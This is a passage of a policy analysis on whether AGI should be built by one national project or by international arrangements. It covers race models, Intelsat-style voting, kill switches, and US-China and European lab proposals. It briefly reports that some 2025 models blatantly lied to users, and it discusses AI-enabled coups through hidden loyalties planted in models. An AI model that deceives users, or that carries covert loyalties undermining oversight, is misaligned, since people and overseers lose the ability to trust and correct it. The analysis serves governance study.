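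Washington's actions so far fall well short of ownership, and they neither merge the AI companies nor stop them competing. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs* describes a gradual route that starts with visibility (reports, tests, lists of large computing clusters), then moves to permission for risky releases, and then to classified development and military dependence. Seizure would come only after those steps had failed or a crisis had struck. By mid-2026 the United States had a voluntary scheme for testing models 30 days before release, and had forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline without settled rules for intervening. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Hashim and Irwin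 report that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI risks and asked an official to set up a way of reporting incidents.

### A model of the race

The main safety argument for merging competing developers is that competition leads them to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this argument.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

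Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose both have chosen a safety level of 0.5 and one considers lowering it by 0.01. Its chance of winning would rise by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which costs it 0.005. Gain and loss cancel, so neither team moves. The general result is

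s = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here it gives 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

How much risk teams take depends on what they know about each other's capability. When each team knows only its own, weaker teams take more risks. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*. With full enmity, a team with capability 0.9 whose rival is at 0.8 can keep a safety level of only 0.1 and still win, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If the rival is at 0.3, the chance falls to 40%.

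Armstrong and colleagues plot their results as curves. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

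Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the relative importance of capability (*µ*) is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than among two.

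Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The model includes only information about capability. Teams in it cannot learn anything about how to make AI safe or show a rival that they have taken precautions, so the result is not a case against openness in general.

A merger may reduce the risk less than the table first suggests. An American national project would still have a Chinese rival, so merging would leave at least two teams. It may also raise enmity, since governments preparing for conflict probably mind losing more than companies do. Suppose five teams with an enmity of 0.5 become two with an enmity of 1. In this example, the added enmity cancels most of the benefit of having fewer teams. The risk falls from 60% to 50% if nobody's capability is known, from 72% to 67% if teams know their own, and hardly at all if capabilities are public.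 If enmity had stayed at 0.5, the risks with two teams would have been 0%, 56% and 42% respectively.

The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. It assumes one winner, one decision about safety, and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. In the model, teams cannot sign agreements, obey regulators or stop halfway, and any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly. If nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, a single unhurried project could still fail. The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power, which is the starting point of the case against a single project.

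### What a merger would change

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western project with several under three headings. They are confident about the direction of only some of the effects.

Merging Western developers into one project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems and customers may prefer a model they can trust.

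A single national project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all Western chips should speed up the American project, and a larger lead would give it more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own efforts in response, or try to hold America back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to order a pause, even with a large lead.

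Evidence on China's likely response is also mixed. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers to steer its AI companies through procurement, standards and computing power, because a takeover could drive away the researchers it needs. But the same article lists a sudden American advance past a dangerous threshold among the events most likely to push Beijing into harsher measures. China's small share of the world's AI chips would limit how far it could speed up, though it has stayed close enough behind the United States that this may not constrain it much.

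Hadshar and Davidson are confident that a single project would concentrate power more than several would, but they are unsure how much more. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five. Careful design could reduce these effects, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But competing companies share their technology to avoid losing customers, while a monopoly would share only because of a policy that it or the government could later drop.

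**Information security.** A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more valuable target, and might attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. A very large project could have more weak points than several small ones, because risk grows with the number of staff and buildings. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that merging projects would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

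They conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stress how unsure they are. Their conclusion depends heavily on their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They put this risk below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. A reader who puts it at 50% could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer one project, if merging the projects would substantially lower that risk.

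They also reject the claim that a merger is bound to happen. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government's interest in the technology doesn't guarantee a merger either, because it can get much of what it wants through contracts.

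In later discussion of the paper, participants disagreed about how safety spreads between developers. Some argued that a single reckless project can ruin things for everybody, so each extra developer adds danger. Others argued that a single careful project can prove safe development is possible and affordable, leaving the rest no excuse. The second view seems more plausible while AI is too weak for one mistake to be fatal, and less so afterwards. It was weakened somewhat in 2025, when several companies released models that blatantly lied and customers kept using them because they were capable. Even taking this into account, one participant who had argued for competition still thought two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

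### Centralising only pre-training

A commenter on the paper proposed splitting the work instead. A single project would do all the pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. The law would ban it from everything else, including selling products and lobbying. More than five companies would then refine its models, build products and compete for customers, so no monopolist would control how people used the technology. Only the project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so Western developers would not race each other at that stage.

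The plan's weak point is that the project would hold the weights of every frontier model. It would need to refine some of them to test them properly and to make AI research assistants for its staff. The project would therefore have highly capable AI agents internally, while the companies would have only what it passed on. Enforcing the ban on other activities would depend on inspectors who could see what those agents were doing. Forethought lists a similar design among the ideas that deserve more work, and the commenter said it was unclear whether anyone could reliably limit such a project's power.

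### Coups and secrecy

The worst outcome of concentrated power is that a few people use the AI to take over the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI that does the helpers' jobs removes this check. The paper describes three routes to a coup. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could hide a loyalty in systems that appear to serve everyone, or a small group could keep exclusive use of AI abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

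A single project makes each route easier. No competitor has similar systems to counter a plot, and few independent experts could find a hidden loyalty in a model. Because everyone else depends on the same models, one successful act of tampering could spread to the army, the ministries and later versions of the model.

Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of a coup is a reason to prefer a national project. He argues that a private chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that no one would try to keep nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies an arsenal each. He would rather rely on courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have lasted for centuries, than on special company boards, which failed their first test. His criticism of boards is fair, given how quickly Altman returned to OpenAI after its board fired him. But generals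 can block an order only while it needs their cooperation, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to change that. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest for the period before AI systems replace most of the people in the chain of command.

Secrecy would make both mistakes and plots harder to catch. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret project would leave a small, overworked group to judge whether its AI was under control. Most of the world's relevant experts would not know there was anything to check. The few leaders who did know would hold enormous power, and nobody would be in a position to object. Kokotajlo doubts that secrecy would help much, because rivals would already be racing and Chinese intelligence would probably find out. The Manhattan Project's leaders told Congress little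 about it, yet Soviet spies still passed its designs to Moscow. Aschenbrenner also wants to avoid repeating this and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Competing companies can be secretive too, and some reportedly keep their strongest models in-house. Kokotajlo's argument therefore applies to any developer that hides its strongest systems. But competition gives companies a reason to release something, and staff who move between firms carry knowledge with them. A classified national project could punish people for talking.

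A developer can disclose what its systems can do, what rules they follow and why it believes they are safe, while keeping its weights and algorithms secret. Publishing everything, including details of training methods, would help competitors and thieves. So security in Aschenbrenner's sense is compatible with much of what Kokotajlo wants.

### Who can afford to stop

The best reply to the fear that a single project would concentrate power is that competing developers cannot pause safely. Aschenbrenner describes a case in which tests of a new system look ambiguous and its developers would like to delay the next training run by three months. A company that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing alone, which supports his argument. A single project could use part of its lead for safety work without anyone else's agreement.

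The project might not do so, because it would have a foreign rival and its director would face the same choice that chief executives face now, with generals and ministers watching. Aschenbrenner himself raises the case where intelligence agencies report that China has just stolen the weights, and he admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle it well.

A pause could also be arranged without merging the companies. Forethought suggests that a central body could have to approve any training run that would produce a much more capable model. That body could tell every company to wait at the same time, so none would fall behind the others by waiting. The regulator would have to understand ambiguous evidence and act within weeks, and Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation can do this. His doubt is reasonable, but the same government would have to staff the national project.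 Hadshar and Davidson similarly say that good versions of either arrangement depend largely on a competent government.

In an analysis summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the United States to keep its options open on the way to superintelligence by investing in safety research, ways to monitor computing power at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. Most of this would be useful whether or not the companies merged.

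### How rival states might respond

A national project would also send a message to other governments. The Cairo Review warns that Washington and Beijing each read the other's modest steps as militarisation. Chinese analysts have already taken the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the presence of the company's engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that American laboratories serve the state. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of his series, argues that his account of security helps create the dangerous world it claims only to describe. The reference article *AI race* says that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely than a race between firms would.

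*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would sit still while a rival pursued AI that could dominate it. A threatened state could spy on the project, sabotage it covertly, attack its data centres or power supply with malware and, as a last resort, bomb them. Since every state could do this to every other, none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that the threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. It opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because such a project would invite an attack, since China would not accept permanent inferiority.

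If they are right, a merger loses much of its appeal, since an openly national project gives rivals the clearest reason to strike. But the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the theory requires governments to know when a rival is getting close. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but they may not detect a breakthrough in algorithms. A government could miss the decisive advance, or mistake an ordinary one for it and start an unnecessary war.

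Events since then strengthen his objection. Even with Anthropic's cooperation and internal data, METR could only place the company's speed-up within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge a hostile, secret project with less information. Under nuclear deterrence, each side also had time to see that the other had tested a weapon, whereas self-improving software might go from tolerable to intolerable in months.

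Secrecy therefore creates more risk between states than people inside a project may realise. Rivals who cannot see what a closed programme is doing have to guess, and if they are considering sabotage, they have reason to assume the programme is far advanced and act early. Kokotajlo's kind of disclosure would give them better information, but only if they believed it.

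## International projects: membership, votes and resources

Several governments could fund and oversee a frontier AI project together. Whether this would spread power depends on which governments join, how they vote, and whether any of them could leave with the technology. Under some proposals, the United States and its allies would build AGI under a treaty. Others would include China or every state, and a few would exclude both the United States and China.

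### How Intelsat shared control

The most detailed plan for a US-led project borrows from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar trace Intelsat's history. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. American officials wanted a quick success and influence in developing countries. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

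In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other nations. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that formed Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

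Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on later members' votes ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. It could therefore block any proposal, but 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of its own. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European members had to agree. For a few matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days so that Europe couldn't block the work indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

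The allies accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, the year Intelsat's satellites first covered every continent, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Rival satellites and fibre-optic cables later cut into Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War removed the US government's main reason for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

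Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a large technical lead may choose to share control. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed, and European governments had concluded that they couldn't build a rival system. The comparison with AGI is weaker because armed forces set up separate satellite systems, so Intelsat's members never had to share control of a weapon. A general-purpose AI would be useful to both soldiers and civilians. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which gives those allies more bargaining power.

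The promise to renegotiate would also be harder to rely on. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill describes how the first AGI project could in effect become a world government. Its governing board would decide what rules the AI follows. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. He thinks this outcome is likely enough to plan for, though he doesn't predict it, and says it depends on how fast and how concentrated progress is. The United States gave up a majority in a telecommunications business in 1973, but a government with a majority on this board would have far more to lose, and the other members would have much less to threaten it with.

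### A treaty with nine founders

MacAskill adapts Intelsat's design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later. The project would work as follows:

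1. Ownership. The United States holds 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries that agree not to train frontier models. Other governments, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages.
2. A ban on outside training. Members may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approves and supervises the work. The project can move this limit as technology changes.
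3. Contracts. The project hires one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pays for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.
4. Shared physical control. Half of the computing power is in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders have access to kill switches that can shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project also encrypts the model weights and gives each founder a part, so that at least six founders must cooperate to unlock them.

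The ban is meant to give the project enough of a lead to pause for a few months if a new system looked dangerous. But China would have to accept the ban, or fall so far behind that its refusal didn't matter. MacAskill would offer countries that stay out of frontier training some of the profits, cheap but limited access to the models, and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade, but that might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to decide its future.

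The project would also be very expensive. MacAskill projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the eight smaller founders would owe at least $150 billion for a single run of that size.

The US government would need a reason to accept partners when American companies already lead. The reasons MacAskill gives include shared costs, scientists from allied countries and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own project. He admits that such threats look unlikely now but expects them to become more credible if governments believe that AGI is close. That belief could also make the United States less willing to share, because the gains from going alone would look larger. President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", created to keep America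 ahead, suggests that his administration doesn't plan to dilute the US lead.

### Counting the votes

In MacAskill's design, countries' votes are proportional to their equity. The United States has 52%, so it can decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

If every share counts toward the total, the founders together have

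52% + 15% = 67%

This passes by a third of a percentage point. If any founder holding more than that refuses, the others need votes from countries outside the founding group. Any four founders can also block a major decision, because only five are then left to support it. Four average founders other than the United States would together own just 7.5% of the project.

However, some shares carry no votes. Companies and individuals can buy equity but cannot vote, and the 10% for countries outside the project presumably carries no votes either, since MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. He gives the United States "52% of votes", which implies that non-voting shares still count toward the total. If the project counted only shares that can vote, the United States would be much stronger:

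| Shares that count | Total | US share of the votes | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Founders, plus other countries that bought all 23 available | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Founders, plus other countries that bought 11 of the 23 | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases the United States has two thirds of the votes, and only the rule about six founders stops it from acting alone. MacAskill's draft treaty, attached to the proposal, omits that rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the draft's wording, if companies bought most of the 23%, the United States might be able to publish the weights or amend the treaty without any ally's support. The omission may be an oversight, but it shows how much power can depend on a line about which shares to count.

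The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. The draft treaty's list includes which company builds the AI, the limits on what rules the AI follows, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights. It doesn't include starting a larger training run or using a model internally to speed up AI research. A safety policy, which members would adopt by a two-thirds vote, could cover both. Without strong terms in that policy, the United States could decide alone how far and how fast to develop AI, and its allies would get a say only when the project wanted to deploy the result. In this respect, US allies were better off in Intelsat, where they voted on budgets and launches.

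### If the United States broke the treaty

Votes restrain a government only as long as it accepts the results. MacAskill includes the kill switches and divided model weights specifically to guard against the United States seizing full control of the data centres once it has AGI.

A kill switch for a data centre in Texas would depend on equipment on American soil, which American engineers could disconnect. It would be harder to defeat if the chips needed regular signals from abroad to keep running, as in the shared off switch that Bostrom suggests for a private company. Even then, it would have to withstand tampering by experts with unlimited physical access to the machines. The founders would also need to agree on whether one leader could shut everything down. If one could, New Zealand would have more power through its switch than through its votes, and a government could threaten a shutdown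 to get its way in an unrelated dispute.

Dividing the encrypted weights protects stored copies, but the weights must be in usable form on the chips while the model runs. Once six founders had unlocked a model, a government that controlled the building might be able to copy it. Chips that keep data encrypted during use would reduce this risk, but a state that physically holds the hardware is about the hardest attacker to defend against.

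If the United States were willing to break the treaty, it might not need to steal the weights, because it could order the project's contractors to train another model at home. Those contractors would probably be American companies whose staff know how they trained the first model, and American firms own most of the world's AI chips.

If the US defected, allies could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines and materials. This would hurt future production but wouldn't stop the US from using chips already in American data centres, so the allies' leverage is strongest well before AGI arrives. The safeguards would probably make a defection slower and more obvious, and foreign staff inside the project could warn their governments early. This would give allies more protection than a purely national project would, but it probably wouldn't stop a president who believed superintelligence was only a few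 months away.

### A CERN for AI and a United Nations project

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are named after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which pools the money of many governments and publishes its findings. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. It is much more selective than the name suggests. It proposes starting with the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later in tiers, with less access to sensitive technology.

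The centre would study how to make AI reliable and understandable, turn promising methods into advanced systems, and work on applications and hardware. Some programmes would fund outside universities and companies, while in-house teams would do work that needed secrecy or close collaboration. Member governments would keep final control through a board of representatives, and two independent expert boards would assess whether the centre was following its mission and when it should scale up or deploy a system. CFG puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. *CERN for AI*, CFG's earlier summary of the idea, recommends one main site for researchers and between one and five for computing.

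Secrecy is the main difference from the original CERN. Physicists can publish the properties of a particle without helping anyone build a weapon, but a published frontier model or training method could help attackers and competitors. CFG's separate tracks are a reasonable response, though the most capable systems would end up on the closed one, making the centre less like CERN as it succeeded.

A project led by the United Nations would have a stronger claim to act for humanity than the coalition of democracies MacAskill proposes, whose nine founding countries have roughly 750 million people, about 9% of the world's population. He accepts that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, and that including China could prevent a race or a war. He still prefers the coalition because he considers it more feasible and less likely to make concessions to authoritarian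 governments. A coalition would also avoid deadlock in the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a decision.

*AGI and World Government* argues that most of the gain from representing more people comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one person in charge to 100 million people represented is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one. But this way of counting treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable, so it makes leaving out more than 7 billion people look like a minor loss, which most of those people would presumably dispute.

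He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, 31% approved. The gap gives some support to his worry that a global democracy could choose authoritarian leaders, but we can't infer from citizens' answers how their governments would vote on an AI project. And 31% is high enough that even a coalition of democracies would need protection against a member that stopped being democratic.

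Voting rules for a worldwide project would be hard to design. If each country had one vote, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Giving each person one vote would let a government gain power by increasing its population, which might become easy if AI systems counted as citizens. MacAskill prefers fixed, weighted votes, though the weights could eventually bear little relation to each country's population.

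### An international monopoly

A worldwide body could go further and become the only developer of advanced AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares this arrangement with treaties that let each country keep developing AI within agreed limits. Such limits require inspectors who can tell what a training run is for, and governments rarely let foreigners examine their military work that closely. With a monopoly, inspectors would mainly need to check that nobody else had enough chips to build a frontier system. They could track chips through the few companies that make them, without judging every program that ran on those chips.

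The idea dates from the start of the nuclear age. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, proposed an international authority that would control all uranium and thorium, from the mines onward. It concluded that no weaker arrangement could handle nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would not accept the version that the United States presented to the United Nations, and both countries went on to build large arsenals.

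According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, AI may suit a monopoly better in one respect, because building frontier models gets cheaper per user as the developer grows. A body that pooled the resources of several major powers might get too far ahead for anyone to catch, which would deter cheating without constant threats. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a stock of chips too small to matter one year could be dangerous a few years later. The weights that Chinese developers have already published would also remain available under a monopoly on new frontier models. If models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, inspectors would have to search much more widely, and a monopoly's advantage over other treaties would shrink.

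The monopoly itself could be dangerous, because its staff might seize power, or a group of states might capture it and exclude everyone else. Poorer countries would have particular reason to distrust a body that rich countries dominated. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that each major power could hold a digital key needed to start a training run. They think the United States and China might be more willing to give each other keys to a shared facility than to their own networks. The project could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them with a conventional strike.

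The keys would slow development, and if every holder must approve every large training run, one government can stop it altogether by doing nothing. People who want AI to advance slowly might welcome this, but the same government could also block a large run needed for a safety fix or a defence against a new cyberattack. An exposed site requires no unanimous vote, but it would let a government act on a false alarm. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not say whether a monopoly would be the best arrangement. They think a club of major powers that restricts the spread of AI to others is easier to achieve, because there is a nuclear precedent for it.

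### A joint US–China laboratory

Two governments could reach agreement more easily than 190, and the two that matter most are the United States and China. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments merge one leading laboratory from each country into the best-funded AI developer in the world, for example by combining OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek".

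One argument for sharing frontier AI with rivals compares it with nuclear weapons. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up new medicines and economic growth, so disarmament is much less attractive. However, an AI model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. The leader in the race could let its rival catch up at any time by sharing the model, and then neither would have a decisive military advantage.

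Neither government would trust the other to share its best model, because each could share an old one and keep a better one secret. A joint laboratory is supposed to solve this problem. If it is always ahead of every other developer, both governments know they have the best AI. The laboratory would train one base model and then adapt a version to each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power for running finished models, roughly equally. Otherwise, one could run far more copies and gain the advantage anyway.

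A joint laboratory would still leave a trust problem, because each government could run a secret project using ideas that its researchers brought home. The arrangement works only if neither secret project gets ahead of the joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib expect high pay, talented colleagues and both governments' AI budgets to keep the joint laboratory in front. A government that put nearly all its chips into the shared project would have few left for a secret one. But someone would have to check where the chips were, so the plan needs much of the same monitoring as other agreements.

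Equalizing computing power may be an even larger obstacle. By Epoch AI's figures, splitting computing power equally between Chinese companies and the five largest American owners would give China more than seven times what it had at the end of 2025. The United States has spent years restricting China's access to advanced chips, and it would have to reverse that policy and help its main rival reach parity.

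Another risk is that each government would refine its own copy of the model and could remove safeguards or train it for war. The joint laboratory would determine who has access to the best model but would have little control over how they used it. Even so, the proposal directly addresses the US–China rivalry, which MacAskill's coalition could make worse. A crisis that frightened both governments might make the proposal look more practical.

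### A partnership of "bridge powers"

Countries without a frontier developer may not want to wait for the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should build frontier models together. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 29 signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It uses the term "bridge powers" for countries with strong research and some computing power, but too little to keep up alone.

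If these countries depend on American or Chinese AI, a foreign government or company can raise the price, read their data or cut them off, but if they avoid it, their economies and armed forces fall behind. Seven months after the memo was published in November 2025, a US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from users around the world, showing that the danger of a sudden cut-off is real.

The case for pooling is mostly economic. The cost of running a model grows with the number of people who use it, but the cost of training it is the same for one country or for twenty. Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the most expensive training run and the most expensive computing cluster in each year:

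| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3.0 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections extend past trends. For training runs, they start from $480 million for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiply by 2.4 each year:

$0.48 billion × 2.4 × 2.4 × 2.4 ≈ $6.6 billion

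Clusters grow by a factor of 1.9 a year. Each figure covers one training run or one cluster, but a leading developer may need several in a year, as well as many experiments that fail. According to the memo's notes, the underlying data are unreliable. The notes also cite much higher forecasts, including Dario Amodei's that runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026. The projections are therefore more useful as a minimum estimate than as a budget.

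The memo claims that existing and planned computing power is probably enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though staying at the frontier would need much more investment. It counts about 79,000 H100-equivalent chips in the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. These counts miss most of the world's chips (Google alone has more than all three combined), but the ratio gives a sense of the gap. For the near future, the memo relies heavily on EU plans for five "gigafactories", AI data centres with at least 100,000 chips each, by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because the EU only opened bidding for them in July 2026.

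Abecassis and colleagues answer that a partnership needn't match American spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money, and a public project could bet on new methods that bigger companies neglect. This approach could plausibly reach a given level of ability once, but staying near the frontier is harder, particularly now that AI helps to build better AI. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that a newcomer would have to catch up with companies that are themselves speeding up. The memo addresses this danger, but as a reason to start soon.

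Its claim about talent is also weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 would include someone born in France who has worked in California for 15 years. The figure counts researchers with some tie to these countries, which is weak evidence of how many would move. Citations also measure academic influence rather than experience running a training job on 100,000 chips. Good salaries and a public mission might attract some of these people, especially those who dislike how companies develop AI.

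The proposed organisation would have a few central sites and appointed leaders who could act without waiting for every government to agree. Members would contribute money, data, chips or staff, and the founders would decide whether to license the models or release them openly. The design is meant to avoid the slow decisions of earlier international projects, but governments that pay billions usually want contracts and jobs at home. Pressure to give every member a site would make it harder to concentrate researchers, which the memo describes as essential.

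The partnership would also need American chips, a weakness acknowledged in the memo's notes. The US government could block their sale, just as it stopped foreigners from using Fable and Mythos. But chips that had already arrived would keep running, whereas a hosted model stops working as soon as its developer ends access. Member countries would therefore gain some protection even before they could make their own hardware. The partnership would also add a competitor to the race, which could increase the pressure to take risks unless it coordinated with existing developers.

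### Europe's new laboratory and gigafactories

European governments have begun to build a similar partnership on a much smaller scale. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to the French presidency's official statement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

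EFAI has initial funding of more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. Participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours of public computing a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours, so this equals

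100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running without a break. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips and that OpenAI used 2 to 3 million of them. OpenAI therefore had roughly 175 to 260 times as much computing power as EFAI will get, if EFAI's chips are about as fast as an H100. Newer chips would narrow the gap, but OpenAI can buy those as well.

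An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and developers might achieve 40% of that in a long training run. At that rate, EFAI's whole five-year allowance would supply about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is not enough for one run at the 10²⁷ limit in MacAskill's treaty. EFAI's funding is similarly limited. By the Oxford memo's projections, €1 billion would pay for about one leading training run at 2026 prices, and CFG asked for at least thirty times as much over three years. Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 raised roughly a hundred times EFAI's initial funding.

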